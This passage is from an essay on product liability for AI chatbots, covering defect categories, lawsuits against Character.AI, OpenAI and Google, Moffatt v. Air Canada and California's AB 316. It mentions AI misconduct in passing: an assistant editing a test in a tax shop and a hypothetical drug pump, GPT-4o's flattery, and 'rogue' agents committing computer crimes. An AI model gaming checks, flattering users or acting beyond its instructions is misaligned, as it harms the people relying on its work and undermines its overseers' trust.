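- A failure to warn exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and the lack of them makes the product not reasonably safe.

The table matches these categories to the faults of a language model.

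| What went wrong | Nearest American category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One served copy is worse than others with the same weights (token fault) | Manufacturing defect | A compiler fault makes one server's copy give wrong doses |
| Every copy has the same avoidable fault (type fault) | Design defect | Training rewards guessing about doses |
| Users do not know about a risk | Failure to warn | The seller does not mention that citations may be false |
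| Someone uses the product improperly (misuse) | A defense, or a reason to reduce the damages, and usually a weak one if the misuse was foreseeable | A user disguises a request for a poison |

The match is imperfect because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, however many items share it. If a supplier delivers bad steel, a whole year's ladders can have a manufacturing defect. A lawyer could similarly argue that the flattery in GPT-4o was a manufacturing defect because every copy departed from the Model Spec. The argument would be worth making because a plaintiff who proves a manufacturing defect does not have to propose a safer design.

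The argument should probably fail, because the Model Spec sets a standard of behavior and doesn't describe how to make the product, as a design does. If every departure from the desired behavior were a manufacturing defect, an airplane that couldn't fly because of bad blueprints would have one even if it was built exactly to them. The closest thing to blueprints for a language model is the training recipe, so if the developer followed it, the fault lies in the design.

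The test for a design defect is close to Floridi and colleagues' test of avoidability. Suppose a health chatbot's wrong doses cause $6 million in injuries a year. Checking each dose against an official table would cost $1 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm, or $4.8 million. The check looks like a reasonable alternative design, so leaving it out looks like a defect. But if the check also withheld correct doses from nurses, causing $5 million in other injuries, it would do more harm than good. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but lawyers argue about the same quantities.

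### Is a chatbot a product?

These American categories apply only if the chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The judge treated the app's failure to confirm users' ages and the characters' humanlike manner as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, but added that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

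Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this approach as "function-focused, design-centric analysis" that courts had already applied to social media. The approach is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's design is harder to separate from its content. A magazine's staples can be defective regardless of what its articles contain, but a model's weights produce both its humanlike manner, which consists largely of words, and its remarks about suicide.

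Character.AI later settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), but other companies still dispute the point. In a suit over another suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the same question as open in the San Francisco proceeding that includes the Raine case.

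Some rulings against AI companies do not settle which label applies. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The dispute was about whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

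Courts can hear a case about a hallucination without finding that a product was defective, because defamation law covers damaging false statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also do not have to decide which failures were malfunctions, because they mainly accuse the company of making false claims about its products. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, help with violence, and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. One charge of deception can cover hallucination, harmful compliance and the conduct of agents if OpenAI called ChatGPT trustworthy and it was not.

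### Blaming the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a version of the argument that a chatbot's agency reduces the company's responsibility. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that a traveler could apply for the bereavement fare after buying a ticket. When the airline refused the refund, Moffatt brought a claim.

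Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the passage in which the tribunal answers that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* adds that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had to pay $812.02.

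The tribunal said the airline's argument implied that its chatbot was a person, though people often describe the case as if the airline had claimed this itself. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent, because employers are generally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not need to examine how the chatbot worked.

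California has gone further with Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026. When an AI system allegedly caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under this narrow ban, a defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. If the tax case came to court in California, the shop could blame the developer's training and the developer could blame the shop's lack of checks, but neither could avoid liability by blaming the assistant.

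The law does not prevent an injured person from presenting evidence that a system acted autonomously. A system that often acts against its instructions needs more supervision, so such evidence may strengthen the case against the company. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Iowa's complaint against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Similarly, under the European directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior is liable when that behavior causes harm.

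Recent proposals also describe AI systems as agents but would make people or companies pay. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity", according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a group of US senators proposes holding the makers and users of advanced models liable to discourage harms including attacks by rogue agents. The article calls the problem "misuse", although a rogue agent may have no malicious user.

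### Do legal labels follow function or cost?

There is good evidence that legal labels depend partly on whether a product did what it was supposed to do, and are not only a way of deciding who pays. Someone who cuts a finger on a sharp kitchen knife normally has no claim against the maker, but someone whose hand slips because the handle snapped may have one. The maker could afford to pay for either injury, so its ability to pay does not explain the difference. A knife is supposed to cut, so only the snapped handle failed to work as it should. The intended design in a manufacturing defect case and the intended purpose in the AI Act similarly set standards that a product can fail to meet.

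In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court said the purpose of product liability was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries from defective products, because the injured people could not protect themselves. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fault in a model's training, that will usually be the developer, since customers cannot retrain the model.

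Cost also influences what counts as a product. In new kinds of cases, Florida's courts consider the purpose of strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). They have extended it to companies that rent out defective goods. A rented ladder works exactly like a purchased one, so its function cannot explain why the law had to be extended.

AB 316 also looks like a rule about who pays for harm, because it excludes the defense of autonomy even when the AI did act autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law's aim as accountability rather than an accurate description of what the AI did. A defender of the functional reading could answer that autonomy was never a good excuse, because a developer who releases a model with dangerous aims has still released a badly designed product. That is a good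 reason to hold the developer responsible, but it doesn't settle whether the AI acted.

The functional reading helps to decide whether a product fell short of a standard, while the cost-allocation reading better explains which failures the law covers and who has to pay for them. A court's finding that a chatbot is defective is therefore weak evidence that one copy was faulty or that the model had no aims, because the court may not have needed to decide either point.

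The shop's overcharged customers would probably have no product liability claim, because the European directive does not cover purely financial losses and American product liability law generally excludes them. The customers would have to seek refunds from the shop, and the shop would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit what it can recover. If the same assistant had edited a test in the same way, and for the same reasons, in the software for a hospital's drug pump and a patient had received an overdose, the patient could have a claim for a defective product.
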